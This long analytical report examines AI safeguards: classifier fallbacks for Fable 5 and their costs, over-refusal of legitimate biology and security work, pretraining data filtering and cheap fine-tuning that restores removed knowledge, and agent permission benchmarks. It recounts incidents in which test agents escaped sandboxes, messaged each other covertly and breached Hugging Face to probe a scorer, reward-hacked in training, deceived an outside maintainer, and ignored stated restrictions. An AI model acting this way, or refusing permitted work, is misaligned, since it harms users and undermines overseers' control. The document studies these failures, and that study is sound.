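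The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an improved classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The evaluation company Mercor ran the same tests on both releases, and its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* quantifies this effect. The overall software score for June is the average of its two parts.

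| Mercor test | June release | July release |
|---|---|---|
| Software work overall (APEX-SWE) | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Debugging from system data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional services (APEX-Agents) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the software test, so the July classifier removed about half of Fable 5's lead over it. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from the data that running systems produce. Since the underlying model was the same, this is among the cleanest measurements of how much a classifier reduces performance. The result also reflects poorly on the classifier, because Anthropic considered the blocked technique routine defensive work.

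The filters had apparently blocked software work less often in June. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks that month and reported no blocks. But the company used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which recorded any switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry that testers could easily miss.

### Loosening the filters

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a biology filter so broad that, the day after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback to a less capable model. Anthropic fixed this example within days. The main change came on 7 August, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe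 harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Everyday health questions, coursework and much clinical work should now reach Fable 5. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, which has lighter filters of its own.

An 85% fall in fallbacks is clearly good for users, but it gives almost no information about safety. Suppose the old classifier flagged 10,000 requests in a million and caught 49 of the 50 harmful ones (invented figures). After an 85% cut, 1,500 flags remain. That total could include all 49 harmful requests or only 30 of them, because nearly all flags are false positives either way. Yet the difference matters enormously:

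$$\underbrace{8{,}500 \times 0.1}_{\text{saved by fewer flags}} = 850 \;<\; \underbrace{1 \times 1{,}000}_{\text{one more harmful answer}}$$

If, as before, each blocked harmless request does 0.1 units of harm and each harmful answer does 1,000, one extra miss per million requests would outweigh the entire benefit. A fallback does less harm than a refusal, so an even lower rate of extra misses would be enough.

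Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It has not published the false-negative rate before or after the change, or for the loosening of the cyber filter that followed in September. Better training examples can reduce false positives and false negatives together, so both rates may well have improved. But a developer can also cut fallbacks by raising the threshold, and the published figures don't show which happened.

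The September change came with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the same figure as a reduction in false positives, which is a stronger claim because an intervention can be correct. Digital Pakistan reports that exploit generation and penetration testing stayed restricted.

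Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much of the effect remained. Vals AI again scored the model twice, once with fallback and once counting every task that needed fallback as a failure.

| Vals AI test, Fable 5.1 | With fallback | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Legal research | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

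The last test is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Fallback models helped with 195 of its 262 tasks, or 74%. A filter can divert this many tasks even if it rarely flags any one step, because long tasks have many steps. With a 2.7% chance of a flag at each step, it would divert 74% of 50-step tasks. According to Anthropic's help page, the classifiers on Opus 5 and 5.5 also check files, search results and whatever else the model reads, so a user can lose the stronger model because of text that somebody else wrote. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.

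Biologists saw a similar pattern. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* covers 10,552 runs on the company's biology benchmarks. Fable 5.1 refused every long task and answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark. It almost always refused work on how pathogens resist drugs or adapt to hosts, which is plainly dual-use, but it also often refused to interpret variations in the human genome, where the danger is much less clear. It never refused questions about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

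How often the model refused depended heavily on the software around it. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, it refused 49.3% of the time with one harness and 16.8% with Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. A typical refusal came after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands, so a user without a fallback lost the work already done.

Users may also pay for requests that are diverted or blocked. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* notes that diverted requests still counted towards the bill. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those flagged for biology. It says this is because false positives are rarest in these categories, but it gives no false-positive rates. Cybersecurity is not one of these categories, which fits the results on SRE Bench.

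### Verified access

Better classifiers can't remove all of these problems for users, because legitimate and harmful research can look the same. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. The company has therefore turned to checking who the user is.

Verification began on a small scale. At launch, only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters. By November, Anthropic had a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for internal research. The cyber programme did not include Opus 5.5. A university laboratory can apply for the life sciences programme as an organisation,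 but a student or an independent researcher may have no organisation to apply through.

Verification also concentrates risk in approved organisations, because a malicious employee or someone using a stolen account can access the model with fewer filters. The developer therefore depends more on monitoring after the fact.

### Were the costs justified?

Critics argue that the filters harm the people they are meant to protect. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, points out that defenders lose time whenever a model refuses to analyse malware, while attackers can use open models that rarely refuse. His main example is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When the company investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, its usual cloud model refused to do the forensic work. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model, which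 delayed its response. Bianco doesn't say which cloud model refused, so the case is better evidence for his general argument than for a complaint about Fable 5.

Bianco also believes that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, the filters stop few attackers, but defenders can switch to the same open models and lose mainly the time it takes to switch. If Fable 5 is still far ahead of open models, defenders lose much more, but so do the attackers who can't use it. Critics therefore can't claim both that the filters deny defenders something uniquely valuable and that attackers can easily get it elsewhere. Anthropic believes the model is far ahead in cybersecurity and biology, and its case for strict filters depends heavily on that.

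Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. By the autumn, Claude Code users were also reporting warnings and refusals when they tried to decompile software (reconstruct readable code from a finished program). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes similar complaints about OpenAI, where an engineer called the restrictions largely accidental. These individual reports don't show how common the problem was.

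Anthropic argued in August that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by "weeks or months". I find this defence mostly convincing for the broad filter at launch. The improved classifier arrived 59 days after the release, and until then users with fallback got answers to biology questions from Opus 4.8, the best Claude model available to the public before Fable 5. Compared with a delay, biologists lost little and most other users gained two months of access, apart from the suspension.

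The defence doesn't cover everything. Anthropic could have tested the filter on questions as basic as "What is protein?" before the release, and it didn't need a hidden safeguard to release on time. The July classifier is harder to judge. It was meant to block a technique that Anthropic considered minor, and it made Fable 5 much worse at debugging, but without it the government might have kept the model offline for longer.

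## Can a dangerous capability be left out of the model instead?

Classifiers, fallbacks and identity checks are safeguards for a model that could do the dangerous thing if nothing stopped it. A model that never learned how would need much less blocking. In the harm formula, leaving the capability out would lower $s$, the damage done by each harmful request the model answers, instead of raising $b$, the share of harmful requests that safeguards block. Honest users would also have fewer requests wrongly blocked, provided the developer could remove the dangerous capability without removing related useful ones.

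### Why capability makes output control harder

In cybersecurity, the useful capability and the dangerous one are often the same. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave a few customers it had vetted access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to look for security flaws and write exploits for them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classified as high severity. It also helped them write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders want exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to test the repair, but attackers want the same exploits to use before the flaw is repaired. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, up from "High" for its predecessor.

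In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that October as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Even that wave is ambiguous, because disclosure gets flaws fixed but also shows attackers where to look until everyone has installed the fix.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of biological and chemical weapons. This is partly a precaution, since the company says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed that threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not pass the next threshold, where a model could stand in for one of the few specialists able to develop novel weapons of these types.

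If $s$ doubles, safeguards must halve the share of harmful requests they miss to keep this part of the harm constant. A classifier that caught 95% would have to catch 97.5%, or 99.5% if $s$ rose tenfold. In the earlier invented example, with bell curves three standard deviations apart, false positives would rise from 9% of harmless questions to 15% if $s$ doubled and 34% if it rose tenfold. Output control can therefore hurt honest users more as models improve, even if the classifiers get no worse.

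### Claude Opus 5: a skill nobody taught

Anthropic has tried a mild version of leaving a capability out. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, but its cyber skill still rose substantially because its general capability improved. This is unsurprising, since finding a security flaw is much like debugging, and Anthropic was trying to make the model better at programming.

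Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test measures how well models find and then exploit vulnerabilities without much human guidance. Opus 5 found them about as successfully as Mythos 5 but was far worse at exploiting them. The missing cyber training may explain the difference, but Mythos 5 could also be stronger for other reasons. Training the same model with and without cyber tasks would be a convincing test.

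Anthropic gave Opus 5 lighter cyber classifiers than Fable 5. The only difference is that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable form of a program. Its classifiers still block searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, which attackers do more often, as well as penetration testing and exploit writing. Anthropic expected them to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. If the source code exception explains the whole reduction, most of Fable 5's cyber interventions must have affected people searching source code for flaws, which is often defensive work.

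These figures are Anthropic's own, and the 85% is what it expected from pre-release testing. Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at the permitted task. Since the model clearly has this skill, Anthropic could relax the filter only by judging that the skill mostly helps defenders. But someone who can already write exploits would still gain from the search.

### Removing the material

A developer can go further and remove the text from which a model would learn something dangerous. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested this at Anthropic. They used a small classifier to score every pre-training document for information about CBRN weapons, removed the documents above a threshold, and trained models from scratch with and without them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would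 give 25%, so the fall relative to what the unfiltered model knew was

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. But the unfiltered model contained little dangerous knowledge, so there was little to remove. Choosing which documents to filter out was also harder than expected. A much larger classifier did best on synthetic test documents, but adding it as a second check slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions.

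In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered more aggressively. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of biothreat vocabulary, or 8.4% of the pre-training documents. In the last stage of training, a weaker version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the stronger filter would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

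Always picking the longest option gets 46% on the public test of biothreat knowledge, so the team excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate version, where the model evaluated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

Removing whole documents also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models of the size they could afford, up to 1.8 billion parameters, have too little dangerous capability to measure. To express the effect, they compared the computation $C$ used to train the filtered model with the computation $C_0$ that an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text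 equally well:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0}$$

The slowdown for the largest model was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects. Filtering became more effective as models grew.

A model can lack knowledge of a subject and still learn to decline questions about it. After brief refusal training, Rathi and Radford's best token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. But the filtered models were poor at telling medical fields apart, so a developer could not easily allow neurology and forbid infectious disease.

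These experiments went better than Anthropic's attempt with cyber skills, probably because the subjects differ. A model can't easily deduce the properties of a particular virus from general biology, but it can deduce a lot about security flaws from ordinary code. Filtering should therefore work best when the danger depends on specific facts.

### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone with a model's weights (its parameters) can fine-tune it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards added after pre-training had failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated text can also remove safeguards added after pre-training, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

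The protection looks much weaker when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50. This assumes the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

Their own experiment used protein language models, which learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins instead of text. Biologists use them to predict how mutations affect a protein. The team removed all viral proteins from the training data of some models. Growing from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved these filtered models' predictions for viral proteins only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models', but 99% as much for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest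 model.

The cost of restoring performance rises with model size. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, it rose roughly in proportion. If that continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested would cost under $8,000. That estimate could be far too low, because the cost rose much faster than size between 150 million and 650 million parameters.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that the model became worse at predicting them. In simplified form, that step is

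$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\ell$ is its prediction error on the removed documents, $\eta$ is the usual step size and $c$ is the strength of the suppression. An ordinary step has a minus sign. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pre-training, was applied here to models already trained on filtered data.

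| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and unlearning | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, recovery took about 20 times as long with suppression as with document filtering alone, and suppression caused almost no loss on general text. Matching an unfiltered model's predictions doesn't restore everything, and the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered one after a longer attack. But recovery can remain very easy even when it takes 20 times as long. It took 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, only about 0.01% of the pre-training data. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that would take less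 than a minute on one Nvidia H100 chip.

Filtering therefore protects well against people who can only ask the model questions, but much less against people who can fine-tune it. For the second group, finding the right data may be the harder task. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but detailed weapons knowledge may not be. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to such data. Their results give this some support, because models that had not seen a family of viruses did not learn to predict its proteins well from other families.

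### When the prompt supplies the facts

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biothreat questions that non-experts would find hard alone but trivial with a short passage to read. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the passage. Circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

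O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may add little. Their argument is convincing for a question with a one-line answer, but less so for a long project, where a capable model could explain and combine many documents that the user only half understands.

The same weakness is useful when the developer runs the model. A company could keep dual-use facts in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge in the model but training it to refuse unless the company's software adds a special marker to the reply. Maiwald and colleagues describe training that concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a few parameters, which the developer can then remove. One training run produces a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Of these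 models, only the reduced version would be suitable to publish, because anyone who downloaded a model with a marker could add the marker themselves.

### Models that anyone can download

Leaving a capability out matters most for models with published weights, because users can run them without the developer's classifiers and can train away their refusals. The developer also can't recall the copies. The absence of the capability is therefore one of the few safeguards that remain, even if a skilled user might easily restore it.

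OpenAI used both filtering and a worst-case test for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it had filtered the pre-training data, especially for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold for biological risk. This is a better test than asking the released model dangerous questions, because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. Outsiders know much less about the filtering. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pre-training.

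Chinese developers, who make many of the most popular open models, have started to hold back cyber capabilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced these capabilities in their latest models before release, while Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. If Tencent and Moonshot did this after pre-training, the experiments above suggest that users could reverse it cheaply. Withholding the weights is more reliable, but it gives up the advantages of an open model. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

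Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation defends open models in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, arguing that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities and that people can fix the vulnerabilities they can see. This is a good reply to worries about flaws in the software a company deploys, but it doesn't address misuse, because an attacker has no reason to install the fix.

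### What attackers can get elsewhere

Open models also limit what a closed model's filters can achieve. Let $k$ be the damage an attacker could do with the closed model's help and $k_0$ the damage with the best available alternative. As long as $k$ is larger, the harm that the filter prevents is

$$M\,b\,(k - k_0)$$

where $M$ is the number of harmful requests and $b$ the share blocked. Suppose $M$ is 100, $b$ is 0.95 and $k$ is 1,000. If the best alternative allows 200 units of damage, the filter prevents 76,000. Once an open model raises $k_0$ to 950, the same filter prevents only 4,750, but it still blocks just as many harmless requests.

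The bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension was close to this second case. Weaker models could reproduce its results, so blocking it kept almost nothing from attackers. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a system for rating jailbreaks. It would consider how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the technique.

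How long a filter stays valuable depends on how quickly open models catch up. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models lagged closed ones by six to twelve months. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues wrote that open models spread dual-use capabilities "a few months" after frontier models are released. The lag may differ by subject, so a general figure is weak evidence about a specialised skill such as exploit writing. If the lag is only a few months for a given capability, strict filters on a closed model mainly give defenders that much time to fix the flaws the model can find. In that case, the developer should loosen the filters as open models improve.

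Filtering dangerous biology out of an open model's training data prevents little harm if another equally capable open model has learned it. The protection therefore depends on nearly every leading open developer filtering it out too.

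## Do output constraints work when the model acts?

Blocking an answer and leaving out a capability both guard against what a person might do with a model's text. An agent, however, acts directly through tool calls, which are commands that other software carries out, such as searching a mailbox, running a program or sending a payment. A person can ignore a bad answer, but a tool call may take effect before anyone reads it.

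A single tool call is also hard to judge, because its danger depends on what the agent has authority to do and often on what it did earlier. The same delete command can be routine if the user asked for it and harmful if the file belongs to someone else. Reading a customer list and posting a file to a website are both ordinary actions, but together they can leak the list.

The harm formula has no term for this, because nobody has made a harmful request and the agent may be doing its task competently. Suppose an agent carries out $T$ tasks and oversteps its authority in a share $a$ of them. If something stops it in time in a share $d$ of those cases, and each of the others does $v$ units of damage, expected harm is

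$$H_{\text{agent}} = T\,a\,(1-d)\,v$$

Training that makes an agent more inclined to stay within its authority lowers $a$. Filters and monitors raise $d$. Containment lowers $v$ by limiting what the agent can reach. Better generation lowers $a$ if agents overstep because they can't do the task properly, but it also raises $v$, because a more skilful agent can do more damage.

### Permissions in plain language

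Agents often work from skills, written instructions for one kind of task that describe the tools to use and the limits of the agent's permission. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models keep to such limits. Its benchmark covers email, e-commerce and file management, with 60 skills and 174 tools. Each has a privilege level from 0, which allows only viewing, to 4, which allows bulk or administrative changes. The models don't see the levels.

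In the first test, a model reads a request and picks one of 20 skills from short descriptions. The right choice is the least powerful skill that can do the job:

$$s^\star = \arg\min_{s \in \Gamma(q)} \ell(s)$$

Here $\Gamma(q)$ is the set of skills that can handle request $q$, and $\ell(s)$ is the privilege level of skill $s$. In the second test, the model receives the full text of one skill and a list of every tool in that field, and picks the tools it would use. An agent may pick a broader tool than it needs because broader tools require fewer details. To move one message, for example, it might pick a tool that reorganises the whole mailbox, because that tool doesn't require it to specify the folder.

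A model fails if it picks something more powerful than necessary or gives no usable answer.

| Model | Failed to pick a suitable skill | Picked excessive tools | Gave no usable answer about tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.5% | 58.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 56.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.7% | 61.2% | 0.0% |
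| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 47.8% | 1.4% |

No attacker was involved, and the requests were ordinary. Every model failed at least 75% of the time on the second test when a broader tool was more convenient, and at least 71% of the time when the request was close to the limit of the skill.

These rates probably overstate the danger. The second test counts any tool outside the reference answer as excessive, even one that only reads data. The models only chose from lists and took no actions, and the first test included no instruction to prefer the least powerful skill. But users rarely give that instruction, so the results are still informative about what agents do by default.

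Li and colleagues conclude that scale "redistributes failure" instead of removing it. Their Gemini results support this. In the second test, the larger Pro failed more often than Flash on plain requests (22.5% compared with 4.5%) but less often on requests where a broader tool was more convenient (82.3% compared with 97.8%). But Claude Opus 4.7 did at least as well as Sonnet 4.6 in all eight settings, which contradicts the paper's statement that no increase in scale brought uniform improvement.

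GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini in every setting, but on the second test this was because it often gave no usable answer. When they gave usable answers, both models picked excessive tools a little under 60% of the time. Larger models therefore overreached less than smaller ones in two families and about as much in the third. The best larger model still failed on nearly half of the requests in the second test.

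The models were given the limits but did not treat them as binding. Li and colleagues therefore want software outside the model to enforce permissions. This is much easier for actions than for text, because a program can block a tool that isn't on a skill's list without understanding the request. But it would fix only the failures in the second test. A person or model still has to decide how much authority a request needs, and a model making that decision has to interpret the request correctly.

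### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden the skill it wanted to measure. From 8 July, agents found ways onto the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

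METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied about 1,300 transcripts with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. So agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

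The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers without exploiting the flaws. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They would have passed if they had submitted the answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had reasoned about getting information on the scorer or access to it, and 21 about helping other agents. An AI system classified the agents' reasoning, and METR had no time to check the results carefully.

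METR found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and that this very rarely held them back. An early account in Fortune (2026), published in July, had suggested that the agents might not have considered their behaviour cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support the employee's statement better than they support Fortune's suggestion.

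### What would have prevented it?

Greater generative capability would not have helped much, because it cannot solve an impossible task, and some agents correctly concluded that theirs was impossible. Agents given more room to reason were also more likely to join the message board. The useful response would have been to report the problem and stop, but a test that rewards only a retrieved answer gives no credit for that, much as most benchmarks give none for "I don't know".

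OpenAI's case for output control is stronger. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the agents' tendency to break into outside infrastructure to under 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested. These are OpenAI's own figures, and METR did not examine the safeguards.

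Even a hundredfold reduction might not have stopped the attack. It would have left about 7 attackers out of 700, and a single agent found both the exposed Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. But most agents joined only after others had made progress, so with so few attackers the attack might never have grown.

Monitoring could also have worked. OpenAI says that its current system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had already received a warning on 27 June, when responders traced suspicious network activity to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or failed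 to act on. A monitor raises $d$ only if somebody responds in time. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

Complete isolation would have protected Hugging Face. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service for installing software, and they found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI closed one route to the internet on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back online by 8 July. Containment therefore has to withstand the ability that such tests are designed to measure.

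None of these other safeguards would have been necessary if the agents had been inclined to stay within their task, but OpenAI's review suggests that training had encouraged them to stray from it. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program got access to the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. Agents did this more often over the training runs that led to the main model in the breach, and they also more often probed infrastructure they weren't supposed to touch.

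This is the best evidence that motives were the underlying problem, but nobody outside OpenAI has verified it. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to investigate such motives and how training produces them, ideally with independent researchers.

### Two tests in Britain

A similar incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between 25 and 28 July. AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity challenges. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent behaved in a sustained and apparently deceptive way towards the maintainer of a software project, who rejected its code. AISI knows of no resulting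 harm.

Containment didn't fail here, because AISI gave the agents internet access as a deliberate part of the test, according to a statement Willison quotes. He points out that AISI had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, and he considers the outcome entirely unsurprising. Cutting off the internet would have prevented all 19 actions, whatever the agents were inclined to do.

The classifiers might have stopped some of them, but these tests can't show how many. More skill would probably have made the deception more convincing. IT Brief UK reports that AISI attributed the agent's behaviour to its persistence in pursuing its assigned objective. That is a problem of motives even if the agent didn't want to harm anyone, because the objective didn't authorise it to involve outsiders. The other five models tested took no such action, which suggests that this persistence varies between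 models, but the comparison is weak without the number of runs for each.

In September, AISI reported on a safer test, in which the people and projects were simulated. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the results for a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.)

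The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Astra was more inclined to attack. The completion rate is a product:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempted}) \times P(\text{succeeded} \mid \text{attempted})$$

If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, success rates of 97% and 21% would produce these results. Greater generative capability may therefore have made the outcome worse without any change in how often the models attempted attacks. But Astra must have attempted an attack in at least 29.2% of runs, which is a high rate for any model. Filters could have blocked some of these attacks, and the simulation contained all of them.

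OpenAI's own test seems to show the opposite. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures for part of this claim. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Both results can be true, because one test covers ordinary work and the other is a hacking exercise without classifiers. An average over ordinary tasks poorly predicts what an agent does when a forbidden route looks useful.

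### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decisions about training and release are evidence of what it lacked. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, it paused training more broadly. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes this pause to an agent that got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. This happened about two months after OpenAI began tightening its containment.

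OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The obstacle seems to have been OpenAI's lack of confidence that the model would stay within limits, and evidently not a lack of skill. Dangerous skill alone did not prevent every kind of release either, since OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers in November despite its "Critical" rating.

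This is only moderately strong evidence about safety in general. Companies have little reason to publicise models they drop for being mediocre, so the known cases overrepresent safety problems. A release decision also shows what stopped a company from selling a model, which may differ from what would reduce harm most.

### Control at runtime or better motives?

Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should aim to make agents controllable, meaning that people can reliably halt, override, redirect or restrict a running system, and that it remains useful when they don't intervene. They consider alignment necessary but not sufficient, because a model that usually behaves well may still fail to stop when told to.

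The ControlBench benchmark gives agents 900 high-risk tasks, each with a restriction or other control condition. An agent built on GPT-5.2 carried on with the forbidden activity in 63% of cases. The rate was 58% with one set of added safety skills and 59% with another. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to make progress.

This supports the finding from FORTIS that models treat written limits as advice. It is weaker evidence for the proposed solution, a separate layer of software that checks every tool call, because the experiments didn't test one. Many of the tasks also came from jailbreak techniques, so some failures may have more to do with misuse than with an agent that can't be stopped. In July, OpenAI could have ended the runs but didn't realise in time that it needed to. When a large share of the agents stopped on 12 July, probably for an unrelated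 technical reason, the attack soon faded.

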